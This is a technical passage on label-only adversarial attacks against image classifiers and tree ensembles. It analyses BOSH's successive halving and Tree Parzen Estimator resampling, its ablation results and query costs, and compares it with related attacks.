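The label-only attacks had only one start each, and a fairer test would have given them more. But restarts alone seem unlikely to close a 28-fold gap. When Xiao and colleagues attacked a tree model, the longest perturbation from about 400 runs was only three times the length of the shortest, although the two groups attacked different models.

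Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate the two difficulties. They gave greedy searches full access to the trees. Each search moved to the neighbouring adversarial point closest to the original input until no neighbour was closer, but the searches defined neighbours differently. On the ordinary MNIST model, a search that could push only one feature across a threshold at a time ended at an average distance of 0.229. Their own attack, which ended at 0.108, moves to any box that differs from the current one in a single tree's output. Such a move can change several features together and so step over a ridge. A slower search that tried every leaf of every tree reached 0.081, compared with a true minimum of 0.043.

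These searches estimated nothing and stopped only when they had no better neighbours to move to, so their errors come from local optima. The one-feature search found a distance about five times the shortest possible, and Sign-OPT's distance, 1.20, was about five times longer again. Local optima seem to account for only part of Sign-OPT's error, and stalling at corners would explain much of the rest. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that during their own search on MNIST, an average of about 125 trees had a threshold exactly at the current point, far more than the ten in the example above.

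Overestimating the minimum distance does little harm to a comparison between models if the overestimate is proportionally similar for each, but on tree ensembles it is not, as the last two rows of the table show. Robust training raised the true minimum distance on MNIST from 0.043 to 0.670, a factor of nearly 16. The gain measured with Sign-OPT would have been a factor of 2.6, and with HopSkipJumpAttack 2.1, because both overestimated the ordinary model's distance far more than the robust one's. The overestimate was much more consistent for Carlini and colleagues' small neural networks. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, training on adversarial examples raised the true minimum by a factor of 4.2 and the distance found by the attack by a factor of 4.3.

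### Recent work on tabular data

Tree ensembles are still among the strongest models for tabular data, such as credit applications or network logs, and researchers have continued to attack them using only labels. After bisection, the 2025 attack in *Boundary on the Table* moves one feature at a time back toward its original value and keeps each move if the label is still wrong. The paper reports success rates of 95% to 100% against XGBoost, CatBoost, random forests and TabPFN, a neural network for tables.

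A success rate measures how often the label changed, not how close the changes were to the smallest possible. The 2025 paper guarantees only a local optimum, meaning that no single-feature step of this kind can make the final change smaller. It measures size with a weighted distance that gives more weight to changes in the features that most influence the prediction. The one-feature search of Zhang and colleagues had much the same stopping rule and ended about five times too far away on MNIST. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features, it ended at a distance of 0.011, while the search over all leaves reached 0.008. Most tables have tens of features, not hundreds, so the HIGGS gap is probably the better guide, but the 2025 paper does not compare its results with exact minima.

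*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests and XGBoost models that detect phishing and network intrusions. It attributes XGBoost's weakness against Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, to the constant output within each box. Adding examples from that attack to the training data raised XGBoost's robustness score on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755. On the intrusion data the gain was only 0.075, but robustness also rose against two other attacks, by 0.081 for HopSkipJumpAttack and by 0.045 for a method that estimates gradients from the model's scores. The paper takes this as a sign that the boundary had moved away from the data and that the model had not just adapted to one attack.

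Agreement between three different attacks is reasonable evidence that the model improved, but it doesn't reliably show by how much, since all three could get stuck more often on one model than on the other. On Zhang and colleagues' MNIST models, both label-only attacks correctly showed that robust training had helped, but they understated the gain by a factor of six or seven.

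## How does a search cut weak directions and resample near strong ones?

The simplest remedy for an unlucky start is to run the base attack from many starts and keep the shortest result, but most of the queries go to runs that end in poor dips. Xiao and colleagues, whose 400 runs on a single digit showed how widely the results can vary, designed BOSH to get the benefit of many starts without finishing every run. It keeps a pool of directions, drops those doing badly before they converge, and adds new ones near those that have done well. They report better solutions than earlier attacks found, with about a tenth of the queries that many random starts use.

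BOSH combines Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose what to try next, with successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst half of a set of candidates. It runs on top of a base attack such as Sign-OPT.

1. Draw $k$ random directions and measure the boundary distance along each. These directions form the pool.
2. Run the base attack for $M$ steps on every direction in the pool. Add the results to a record of all the directions tried so far and their boundary distances.
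3. Rank the pool by boundary distance and drop the worst half.
4. Split the record into good and bad directions, and estimate how densely each group fills the space of directions. Draw candidates from the good group's density, keep the one that looks most typical of the good group and least typical of the bad, and add it to the pool. Repeat this for each replacement.
5. Lengthen $M$ and return to step 2. At the end, return the direction with the shortest boundary distance.

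Xiao and colleagues start with $k=30$ directions, count the best 20% of the record as good, and draw 100 candidates for each replacement. The attacker compares these candidates using only the record, then queries the classifier only with the chosen one. They set the rest of the schedule separately for each dataset.

This upper layer is gradient-free because it ranks distances and compares densities without estimating a gradient. The whole attack is gradient-free only if its base attack is too, which is true of the Boundary Attack but not of Sign-OPT.

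### What halving saves

Both parts of BOSH come from hyperparameter tuning, which means choosing settings, such as the learning rate, before training a model. Testing one combination of settings means training a model with it, which may take hours, and there are far more combinations than anyone can test in full. But a half-trained model already has an error rate, so the tuner can abandon a combination that looks hopeless without finishing its training. In an attack, each starting direction corresponds to a combination of settings, each step of the base attack to a stretch of training, and the boundary distance to the error.

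Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied successive halving to hyperparameter tuning. Karnin, Koren and Somekh had devised it in 2013 for choosing among options with random payoffs, where each trial of an option is a fresh draw around a fixed average. In tuning, each candidate's result instead moves toward a final value at an unknown rate. In one experiment, on film ratings, Jamieson and Talwalkar compared 64 candidates that differed partly in the scale of their random starting values. Dividing the effort equally among them took two to eight times as long as halving to reach a given error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Non-stochastic best arm identification*, lecture notes from a course that Jamieson taught, give non-convex optimisation as their first example. This is the search for the lowest point of a function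 that may have many dips, and BOSH applies successive halving to a problem of this kind.

The saving is easy to compute if every round has the same length. The first round runs $k$ directions for $M$ steps, the next runs half as many, and so on:

$$kM+\frac{kM}{2}+\frac{kM}{4}+\dots<2kM .$$

With 32 starts and $M=10$, five rounds take 620 steps and leave one direction that has had 50 steps. If a full run takes 200 steps, finishing this one brings the total to 770. Running all 32 to the end would take 6,400 steps, about eight times as many. At 200 queries per step, a slight underestimate for Sign-OPT, the search with cuts uses 154,000 queries and the full runs use 1.28 million.

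Replacing cut directions reduces this saving. If each cut adds two new directions, the pool shrinks toward four instead of one, and twenty rounds take about 1,360 steps. If each cut refills the pool to 32, twenty rounds take 6,400 steps, as many as with no cuts. The attacker then saves no steps but tries 336 starting directions instead of 32. Whether that helps depends on how good the new directions are.

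Jamieson and Talwalkar's own version gives each round the same share of the total budget, so each survivor gets more steps as the number of candidates falls. With 8 candidates and 240 steps, each of the three rounds gets 80 steps: 10 for each of eight candidates, then 20 for each of four, then 40 for each of two. The winner gets 70 steps in total, compared with 30 if all eight had shared the budget equally. Lengthening $M$ in BOSH has a similar effect. It also helps replacements, which enter the pool unrefined and have to compete at the next cut with directions already refined over several rounds.

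In theory, halving's advantage over equal division grows with the number of starts. Jamieson and Talwalkar analyzed a case where the candidates' final values are evenly spaced and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of steps taken. A budget proportional to $8n\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ then lets halving find the best of $n$ candidates, while equal division can need $2n^2$. For 1,000 candidates, these figures are 80,000 and 2,000,000. For 30, the size of BOSH's pool, they are 1,200 and 1,800, a much smaller advantage. This is a worst-case comparison, and an actual search may gain more.

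### When to make the first cut

Cutting is useful only if a direction's current rank helps predict where it will end up. We can check this on the curve from the two-dimensional example, which has its best direction at 0° and two poorer dips near ±116°. Eight starts are spaced 45° apart, beginning at 10°, and the base attack turns each one 5° downhill per step until it reaches the bottom of its dip. The table gives the boundary distance before the first step, after five steps and after six.

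| Start | At once | After 5 steps | After 6 steps | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55° | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 100° | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 145° | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 190° | 1.46 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 235° | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 280° | 1.12 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 325° | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

If the search cuts immediately, it keeps 10°, 235°, 100° and 325°. It drops 55°, which ranks seventh because it starts high on the slope, even though that slope leads down to the best direction. Two of the starts it keeps, 235° and 100°, are already near the bottom of a poorer dip and can improve only slightly.

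Mistakenly dropping 55° does no harm here, because 10° and 325° lead to the same place, but it would without those two starts. An immediate cut of the remaining six keeps 235°, 100° and 145°, and the search ends at 0.79. If the attacker waits five steps before cutting, 55° ranks fourth of the six and is still dropped, but after six steps it ranks first.

Delaying the cut loses much of the saving. The slowest starts need 11 steps to converge, so running all eight for that long takes 88 steps. Cutting immediately reduces the total to 44, while cutting after six steps reduces it only to 68. $M$ has to be large enough for the ranking to be informative, but small enough to cut the bad starts before they use most of their queries.

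Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe this trade-off for a fixed budget $B$ split among $n$ candidates, so that each gets $B/n$ on average. Trying more candidates raises the chance of including a good one but leaves less budget for each, so the early rankings are less reliable. They imagine a band around each candidate's final value that contains its current value and narrows over time. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once their bands no longer overlap, which happens when each is within half the gap between their final values. On the worked curve the gap is 0.29, and the start at 55° comes within half that distance of its final value after eight steps. The order is already right after six, because the base attack keeps only improvements, so a start stays ahead once its current distance is below another start's final distance.

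The attacker therefore needs to wait longer when the final values are close together or the search converges slowly. The 400 Sign-OPT runs on the MNIST network ended so close together that picking the best one early would be difficult, but a wrong choice would increase the final value by at most 14%. On the tree model, a wrong choice could triple it. The larger gaps on the tree model should also show up sooner, unless the best run stalls at a corner for a while.

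An attacker who sees only the distances so far cannot know when the bands have separated. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing how fast a candidate converges, one cannot rule out that it will turn out best. For example, a search that has stayed at 0.79 for a thousand steps may be on a plateau just before a steep drop. Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove a fallback guarantee that bounds how much worse the survivor's final value can be than the best one. The bound is $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times the largest error that can remain after the first round, or ten times that error for 30 starts. The guarantee is therefore almost useless if the first round is very short.

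Hyperband runs successive halving several times, each with the same budget, ranging from many starts with short first rounds to a few starts with long ones, so it doesn't have to choose one trade-off. This takes several times as much computation as a single well-chosen schedule, but it protects against a badly chosen one. BOSH uses a single schedule for each dataset, so an attacker has to find a suitable $M$ before attacking a new kind of model.

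Even a correct ranking can leave the pool poorly spread. After six steps, the best three starts on the worked curve are 10°, 325° and 55°, and all three are heading to 0°. Cutting by distance alone does not check for duplicates, so over time the pool tends to fill with searches that will end in the same dip. Cutting also cannot find a better dip that no start could reach, so the search needs another source of new directions.

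### Where the new directions come from

The replacements come from the Tree Parzen Estimator, or TPE, which Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. A Parzen estimator, also called a kernel density estimator, turns a set of points into a smooth density by placing a bell-shaped bump on each point and averaging the bumps. The width of the bumps is called the bandwidth. "Tree" refers to settings that exist only when other settings have certain values, such as the size of a third layer in a network that may have only two. Directions have no such structure, because every direction has all $d$ coordinates.

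TPE models the distributions of good and bad settings, whereas most Bayesian optimisation predicts the result from the settings. For an attack, let $y$ be a boundary distance and let $y^*$ be the threshold below which a share $\alpha$ of the recorded distances fall. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the density of the directions whose distances fall below $y^*$, and $h(\theta)$ the density of the rest. Papers on TPE write $g$ instead of $h$, but here $g$ already stands for the boundary distance.

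A new direction is worth trying if its distance is likely to fall well below the threshold. Its expected improvement is the average amount by which it does so, counting zero when it does not:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta)=\int_{-\infty}^{y^*}(y^*-y)\,p(y\mid\theta)\,dy .$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid\theta)=p(\theta\mid y)\,p(y)/p(\theta)$. Everywhere in the integral $y$ is below the threshold, so $p(\theta\mid y)$ is simply $\ell(\theta)$ and can move outside. The overall density of directions is the mixture $p(\theta)=\alpha\,\ell(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,h(\theta)$. Therefore

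$$\mathrm{EI}(\theta)=\frac{A\,\ell(\theta)}{\alpha\,\ell(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,h(\theta)}=\frac{A}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{h(\theta)}{\ell(\theta)}},\qquad A=\int_{-\infty}^{y^*}(y^*-y)\,p(y)\,dy .$$

$A$ is the same for every direction, so the expected improvement varies only with $h/\ell$. It grows as this ratio falls, so the best candidate has the largest $\ell/h$.

Replacing $A$ by $\alpha$ in the last formula gives the probability that the new direction beats the threshold. With $\alpha=0.2$, a candidate that is equally typical of both groups has a 20% chance. If $\ell$ is four times $h$, the chance is 50%, and if it is sixteen times $h$, the chance is 80%. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so they rank candidates in the same order. *A General Recipe for Likelihood-free Bayesian Optimization* (2022) makes this point to dispute the usual description of TPE. TPE's score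 measures how likely an improvement is but not how large it might be, since the model treats all good directions as equally good. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, concludes that TPE tends to search near what has already worked.

On the worked curve, suppose the best two of the eight starts, 10° and 235°, form the good group, the other six form the bad group, and each bump has a bandwidth of 20°. For two candidates drawn from around 10°, $\ell$ is about 16 times $h$ at 5° but only 2.2 times $h$ at 35°, which is closer to the bad start at 55°. TPE therefore picks 5°, where the boundary distance is 0.51, over 35°, where it is 0.91.

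The main text and pseudocode of the BOSH paper mistakenly select the candidate with the smallest $\ell/h$, which would pick 35°. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that the largest is right, as do Watanabe's algorithm and the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). Bergstra and colleagues score candidates by the inverse ratio, $h/\ell$ in the notation used here, for which the smallest value is best. The mistake may have come from inverting that ratio without changing "smallest" to "largest". Xiao and colleagues link no code, so it is unclear which rule produced their results. The other settings closely match those in Bergstra and colleagues' tuning paper, which also began with 30 random points and picked the best of 100 candidates, but counted 15% of the record as good instead of the BOSH paper's 20%.

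Watanabe found that a small good group makes TPE search further beyond the regions that currently look best. The group's density has few, narrow peaks, and after a few poor results near a peak, $h$ is high there too and the search moves elsewhere. On a test function with several dips, TPE reached the best region after about 100 evaluations when the good group grew only with the square root of the record's size, and after about 500 when the group was a fixed share of the record. This seems to count against BOSH's fixed 20%, but Watanabe also notes that a larger group can cover more dips at once, so a large share does not necessarily do badly.

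Resampling can cross a ridge that the base attack cannot. If the only good directions on the curve are at 100° and 235°, a draw centered on 100° with a bandwidth of 20° has about a 4% chance of landing below 64°, in the range that leads to the best direction. Once the search at 100° has settled at 116°, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Whether resampling finds something new or only makes copies depends on how wide the bumps are relative to the dips. Bergstra and colleagues also mix a broad prior into the density, with the same weight as one stored point, so that TPE occasionally tries points unrelated to those it has stored.

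The recorded distances can steer the search away from good directions. A start such as 55°, with a distance of 1.18, belongs to the bad group although it leads to the best direction. It raises $h$ nearby, which makes new draws on that side of the dip less likely. Tuning has a similar problem, because a model's error after an hour of training is a poor predictor of its error after a day. *BOHB* (2018), an earlier method cited by Xiao and colleagues, combines Hyperband with a close relative of TPE. Once it has enough results from the longest runs, it fits the densities only to those. An attack could similarly record only directions that have survived a few cuts.

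Bayesian optimisation more often uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and an uncertainty at every point. *BORE* (2021) notes that a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of results, while TPE's grows linearly. In tuning experiments by Bergstra and colleagues, choosing the next point after 200 trials took about 150 seconds with a Gaussian process and 10 seconds with TPE. An attack that runs 30 directions through many rounds soon has more than 200 results.

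### What a density means in thousands of dimensions

Bergstra and colleagues designed TPE for models with ten to perhaps fifty settings, but an MNIST direction has 784 coordinates and an ImageNet direction has 150,528. After the first round, BOSH's good group contains about six directions, and six points in 784 dimensions give almost no information about where other good directions lie. Li and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, report that standard Bayesian optimisation does about as well as random search in high dimensions. The number of trials Bayesian optimisation needs grows exponentially with the dimension unless the problem has special structure.

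What the density does in practice is clearest from how one draws from it: pick one of the stored directions at random and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth $b$ to every coordinate. In many dimensions, the noise has a length very close to $b\sqrt d$ and is almost perpendicular to the stored direction, which has length 1. The new direction therefore tilts away from the old one by an angle of

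$$\arctan\!\big(b\sqrt d\big).$$

With an illustrative bandwidth of $b=0.01$, which is not a setting from the BOSH paper, the tilt is about 16° for MNIST, 29° for CIFAR-10 and 75° for ImageNet. The new direction is therefore close to the original on MNIST but far from it on ImageNet. To keep the tilt constant, the bandwidth has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. A 16° tilt on ImageNet requires a bandwidth of about 0.0007.

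The usual automatic rule, Scott's rule, does not solve this. BOHB uses it to set the bandwidth, multiplying the spread of the stored points in each coordinate by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of points. With hundreds of dimensions, this factor is close to 1 for any practical number of points. Directions scattered at random have a spread of $1/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, so the noise has a length of about 1 and the tilt is about 45° for every dataset. The angle depends on how the stored directions are scattered, not on how wide the dips in the boundary are.

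A large tilt gives the new direction a large starting distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat near a well-refined direction, the tilt multiplies the boundary distance by $\sqrt{1+b^2d}$. With $b=0.01$, the replacement's starting distance is 4% larger than the original's on MNIST, 14% larger on CIFAR-10 and four times as large on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the next cut would probably remove the replacement unless $M$ were large enough for the base attack to reduce that distance first. If the boundary is flat there, the base attack will reduce it by returning the replacement to the original direction.

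Even resampling at 75° to a good direction gives the base attack a much better start than a fresh random draw. At that angle, the new direction has a component along the good one equal to a quarter of its length. For a random direction, the component is typically less than half a percent, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost always within half a degree of a right angle.

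The ratio $\ell/h$ adds little to this. The best of 100 draws is about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average along any one line, such as the line leading away from the nearest bad direction. With $b=0.01$, this is a shift of 0.025, or at most 1.4°, compared with a random tilt of 16° or more. The ratio can also affect which stored direction gets copied, because it favours good directions that are far from every bad one. On image data, resampling in BOSH is closer to randomly disturbing the best directions so far than to learning where good ones lie. The reversed rule in the pseudocode may have done little harm there for the same reason, since all 100 candidates come from the good group anyway. With ten features, the same noise tilts a direction by less than 2°, so the effect of choosing among candidates is comparable to that of the noise, and reversing the choice would matter more.

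A search over directions needs a single density over all coordinates, because a direction shortens the distance to the boundary through the combined effect of its coordinates. The original TPE instead gives each setting its own one-dimensional density and draws each value separately. Applied to directions, this would take the first pixel's change from one good direction, the second pixel's from another, and so on. With six good directions at right angles to one another, the mixture would be at about 80° to each of them, even without noise. BOHB uses a single density over all settings, so each draw stays near one stored point and keeps the relations between its coordinates.

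Two changes could help the resampling make better use of its record. The first, used in *BORE*, is to replace the pair of densities with a classifier trained to separate good points from bad ones, whose output ranks points in the same order as $\ell/h$. This avoids estimating densities in a space where six or sixty points are far too few, though the classifier still has to learn from the same few points. The second is to search in fewer dimensions. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) runs Bayesian optimisation with labels alone but restricts the changes to a low-dimensional subspace of the image. It reports success rates two to ten times those of earlier attacks, with a tenth to a twentieth of the queries. In a subspace of 100 dimensions, a bandwidth of 0.01 tilts a direction by about 6° whatever the size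 of the image. However, the search can no longer reach adversarial examples outside the subspace, which may well include the nearest one.

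## What did cutting and resampling gain, and at what cost?

Xiao and colleagues tested BOSH on 100 test images from each of three datasets, with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. With Sign-OPT as the base attack, BOSH lowered the average distortion from 1.07 to 0.91 on MNIST, from 0.14 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.43 to 1.18 on ImageNet. A single Sign-OPT run therefore overstated the distance to the boundary by at least 21% on ImageNet and roughly 40% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 18% already seen on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 percentage is uncertain because the distortions are rounded to two decimals.

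### What each part contributes

Searches on the MNIST network with some parts of BOSH removed show what each one adds.

| Search | Average distortion | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| One start | 1.07 | about 25,700 |
| 30 starts, no cutting | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| 30 starts, cutting only | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| 30 starts, cutting and resampling | 0.91 | 252,014 |
| 100 starts, no cutting | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |

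The query count for one start is an estimate from the two searches without cutting, both of which used about 25,700 queries per start.

Cutting saved 79% of the queries and made the result only 0.01 worse. That loss is too small to mean much, since Sign-OPT's single-start average on MNIST differs by 0.02 between two of the paper's tables (1.07 and 1.05). The early rankings were evidently good enough to keep a start that would end close to the best of the 30.

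Resampling added about 91,000 queries and lowered the average distortion by another 8%. Plain restarts needed 100 starts and ten times as many queries to reach the same level. This is the tenfold saving that Xiao and colleagues report, but BOSH still uses about ten times as many queries as a single run.

An attacker with 252,014 queries could instead run Sign-OPT in full from about ten random starts and keep the best result. The table doesn't include that search, but its figures put bounds on the result. Each extra random start helps less on average than the one before, so nine extra starts must give at least 9/29 of the 0.09 reduction that 29 extra starts gave. Ten starts would therefore average between 0.98 and 1.04. BOSH's 0.91 is 7% to 13% lower, so it keeps most of its advantage when both methods use the same number of queries.

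We can use the same reasoning to check whether resampled directions are better than fresh random ones. With cutting, each start takes about 5,400 queries, so the queries used for resampling would have been enough for about 17 more random starts. A search with 47 starts and cutting would average roughly 0.94 to 0.97. Resampling seems to improve on that by 0.03 to 0.06, which is modest but larger than the discrepancy between the paper's tables.

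The plain restarts also suggest why fresh starts are inefficient. Going from 30 starts to 100 still lowered the average by 0.07, which means that many images have a better dip that most starts miss. If each image had exactly one such dip and all of them were equally hard to find, the averages would fit each start having about a one in 40 chance of finding it. Ten starts would then find it on only 22% of images, and 30 starts on about half.

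None of this shows that BOSH's gains come from its statistical model. Comparing BOSH with a simpler version that only adds random noise to the best directions found so far, using the same number of queries, would show whether the ratio of the two densities contributes anything. If the simpler version did equally well, an attacker could leave out the model.

### More starts or simply more queries?

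On MNIST, the extra queries alone probably don't explain the gain. In Sign-OPT's original experiments, a single start reached 1.09 after 14,000 queries, and here it reached 1.07 after about 25,700. The two experiments used different images, but the search improved so little with nearly twice the queries that it had probably converged.

The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because Xiao and colleagues give no query counts for it. In the original Sign-OPT experiments, which used one start per image, the ImageNet average fell from 2.99 after 30,000 queries to 1.21 after 160,000. The baseline of 1.43 may therefore come from runs that had not finished, and BOSH's 1.18 is barely below the 1.21 reached from a single start. Part of the 17% gain could come from a larger query budget. A comparison at equal query counts would settle this, and it matters more on ImageNet than on MNIST because slope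 estimates in 150,528 dimensions are so noisy.

Xiao and colleagues also report shorter perturbations with two other base attacks, the Boundary Attack and OPT. This supports their description of BOSH as a general method that can be added to any search of this kind. The gain with the Boundary Attack shows that a pool can improve even a fully gradient-free search.

### Trees and a guarded classifier

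BOSH also improved on Sign-OPT when attacking gradient boosting decision trees on MNIST and HIGGS. There are again no query counts, so it is unclear how many queries each improvement took.

A pool should help most on tree models, because their boundaries have many dips. It may still leave a large error on models with hundreds of features, because better starting points seem unlikely to make up for a base attack that stalls at corners. HIGGS is more promising because it has only 28 features, which gives the density model a realistic chance of learning where good directions lie.

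The last target was a network guarded by a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The detector estimates how many dimensions the data fill around an input, based on how the distances to its nearest neighbours grow, and flags inputs where the estimate is unusually high. A gradient-based attacker has to find a way to differentiate through this calculation. A label-only attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one black box and count a query as successful only if the label is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the input.

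The detector makes the search harder, though. A ray may enter a region with the wrong label and travel some distance before it reaches a point the detector doesn't flag. The set of successful inputs can therefore break into more pieces, which gives the boundary distance more jumps and local optima. Xiao and colleagues report a gain from BOSH here too, but again give no query count.

### A comparison with gradients, and a missing replication

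Xiao and colleagues also compare BOSH with Carlini–Wagner, but they gave Carlini–Wagner one start and BOSH a pool of 30. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of BOSH's method from the benefit of trying many times. Restarting Carlini–Wagner might have made little difference on MNIST, since its results on one digit varied little between runs, but they may vary more on other datasets. The white-box results are also nearly the same as the label-only ones, so they add little as a separate test.

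Nobody appears to have replicated BOSH or built a later attack on it, and the last version of the paper, from October 2019, is still headed "Work in Progress". The ablation is good evidence that cutting saves queries, and this agrees with how successive halving performs elsewhere. The evidence that resampling finds better directions comes from one group's runs on 100 images, and it is unclear which selection rule those runs used.

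### What a quarter of a million queries means

The cost of plain restarts grows in direct proportion to their number, whether or not the attacker has gradients. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which describes a gradient-based search for the nearest boundary, puts its cost at

$$N_{\text{iter}}\times N_{\text{restarts}}\times(2\ \text{forward passes}+1\ \text{backward pass}),$$

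plus three forward passes per restart. With 100 iterations, 100 restarts would take about 20,300 forward and 10,000 backward passes. The 100 Sign-OPT starts in the table took 2.57 million queries, each of which is a forward pass. For an evaluator who owns the model and can trust its gradients, plain restarts are therefore cheap enough that there is little need for cutting. BOSH is useful mainly when gradients are missing or misleading.

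An evaluator without usable gradients can still run BOSH on a small model. Attacking 100 images takes about 25 million forward passes, which is a modest amount of computing for an MNIST network. But an outsider attacking a paid service would pay about $250 per image at an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand queries, and the service could notice that it was receiving 252,014 nearly identical pictures.

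Recent label-only attacks use far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* reports results at four budgets from 500 to 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues (2026) allow between 5 and 5,000 queries per image on ResNet-50 and up to 40,000 on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. BOSH's MNIST search used 50 times the 5,000-query ResNet-50 budget, and a single uncut Sign-OPT run used five times that budget.

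These budgets are for an easier task, because both studies count an attack as successful once its largest change to any pixel falls below a fixed limit. In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, the attack succeeded on all 200 ResNet-50 images within 3,000 queries, with a median of 39 queries. This result doesn't show how much smaller the change could have been, which BOSH is designed to find out.

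The CLIP results suggest a way to reduce the number of queries BOSH uses. With a query budget of 40,000, the attack needed a median of 103 queries but an average of 1,555, so a minority of difficult images used most of the queries. BOSH gives every image an equally large pool of directions. An attacker could instead start with a few directions on each image and add more only where the results disagree, although agreement between a few runs does not prove that they have found the best dip.

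The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of cost, because some queries can cost more than others. A service might, for instance, suspend an account that submits too many images of a forbidden kind, which makes queries on one side of the boundary riskier. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) changes both the search and the gradient estimate to balance the two types of query, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. Almost all of BOSH's queries come from its base attack, so making these changes to the base attack would probably benefit BOSH too.

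The attacker's own computation also takes time. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) reports average running times for four label-only attacks, ranging from 25 to 300 seconds on ImageNet and from 24 to 169 seconds on CIFAR-100. A method that saves queries by doing more calculation between them may not finish sooner, especially if the evaluator runs the classifier on the same machine.

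### Bayesian optimisation with a thousand queries

BOSH makes hundreds of thousands of queries and uses Bayesian optimisation only to suggest new starting points. Shukla and colleagues use it as the main search method and allow at most 1,000 queries. They fix the maximum size of the change and look for a change within that limit that produces any wrong label. For L2 attacks, they search over the strengths of a few hundred low-frequency waves, which add up to a smooth pattern across the image. In one example, this reduces the search from 150,528 pixel values to 972 numbers.

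The search begins with five random patterns. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, picks the pattern with the largest expected improvement, scales it down if it exceeds the limit, and queries the classifier. A wrong label scores 0 and the original label scores −1. The search stops at the first wrong label.

Because of this stopping rule, every result in the record is −1 until the attack succeeds, so the Gaussian process has no data on which patterns came close. It can only estimate where its uncertainty is highest, which steers the search away from patterns already tried, as Shukla and colleagues explain. In effect, the attack spreads its queries evenly over a small space of smooth patterns. BOSH gets more information from each direction because it measures a distance, but each measurement takes several queries.

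The following results are for ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 20. Each attack's average query count includes only the images on which that attack succeeded.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 27.0% | 538 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 28.4% | 877 |
| OPT | 32.5% | 758 |
| Sign-OPT | 43.5% | 858 |
| Sign-OPT, smooth patterns only | 56.0% | 903 |
| Bayesian attack, random patterns | 33.3% | 48 |
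| Bayesian attack, smooth patterns | 66.7% | 55 |

Restricting Sign-OPT to smooth patterns closes just over half of its gap with the Bayesian attack. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the Bayesian attack's smooth patterns with random ones, its success rate halved and fell below ordinary Sign-OPT's. The choice of search space therefore matters at least as much as the Bayesian optimisation. Part of the Bayesian attack's remaining advantage comes from the small budget of 1,000 queries, which allows Sign-OPT only a few steps because each slope estimate uses 200.

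The main claim, that the Bayesian attack's success rate is two to ten times as high, fits the experiments that limit the largest change to any pixel. In the L2 experiments, its success rate was only 1.2 to 1.75 times that of Sign-OPT. The limit of 20 is loose, at about 17 times the average distance that BOSH reached on ResNet-50. With a limit of 5, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 20% of images and Sign-OPT on 14%.

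*BO-DBA* (Zhang and Yu, 2021) also uses Bayesian optimisation because attacks that estimate gradients from labels need too many queries. Both methods use it in place of the gradient estimate.

### Dropping images instead of directions

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that saves effort by dropping whole images. The attack has full access to the model and tries to lower its robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Any adversarial example within that limit counts equally, however far it is from the original image, so effort spent on an image that will never yield one is wasted.

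Before each restart, the attack ranks the remaining images by the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. It discards those with the lowest values, which are furthest from being misclassified. The discarded share starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points per restart until it reaches 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The remaining images get more steps each time, from 25 up to 50.

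Like successive halving, the rule depends on the ranking becoming more reliable as the attack continues. In trials on five defended models, images that eventually yielded an adversarial example were spread over the top 60% of the ranking after 100 steps, but later moved into the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to cut few images at first and more once the easy and hard ones have separated.

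Adaptive Auto Attack also learns where to start, by recording which changes in the model's output scores preceded successful attacks and biasing later starts toward those changes. This resembles resampling in BOSH, but it pools information across images and works with the output scores. A CIFAR-10 model has only ten scores, so even a few successes can be informative.

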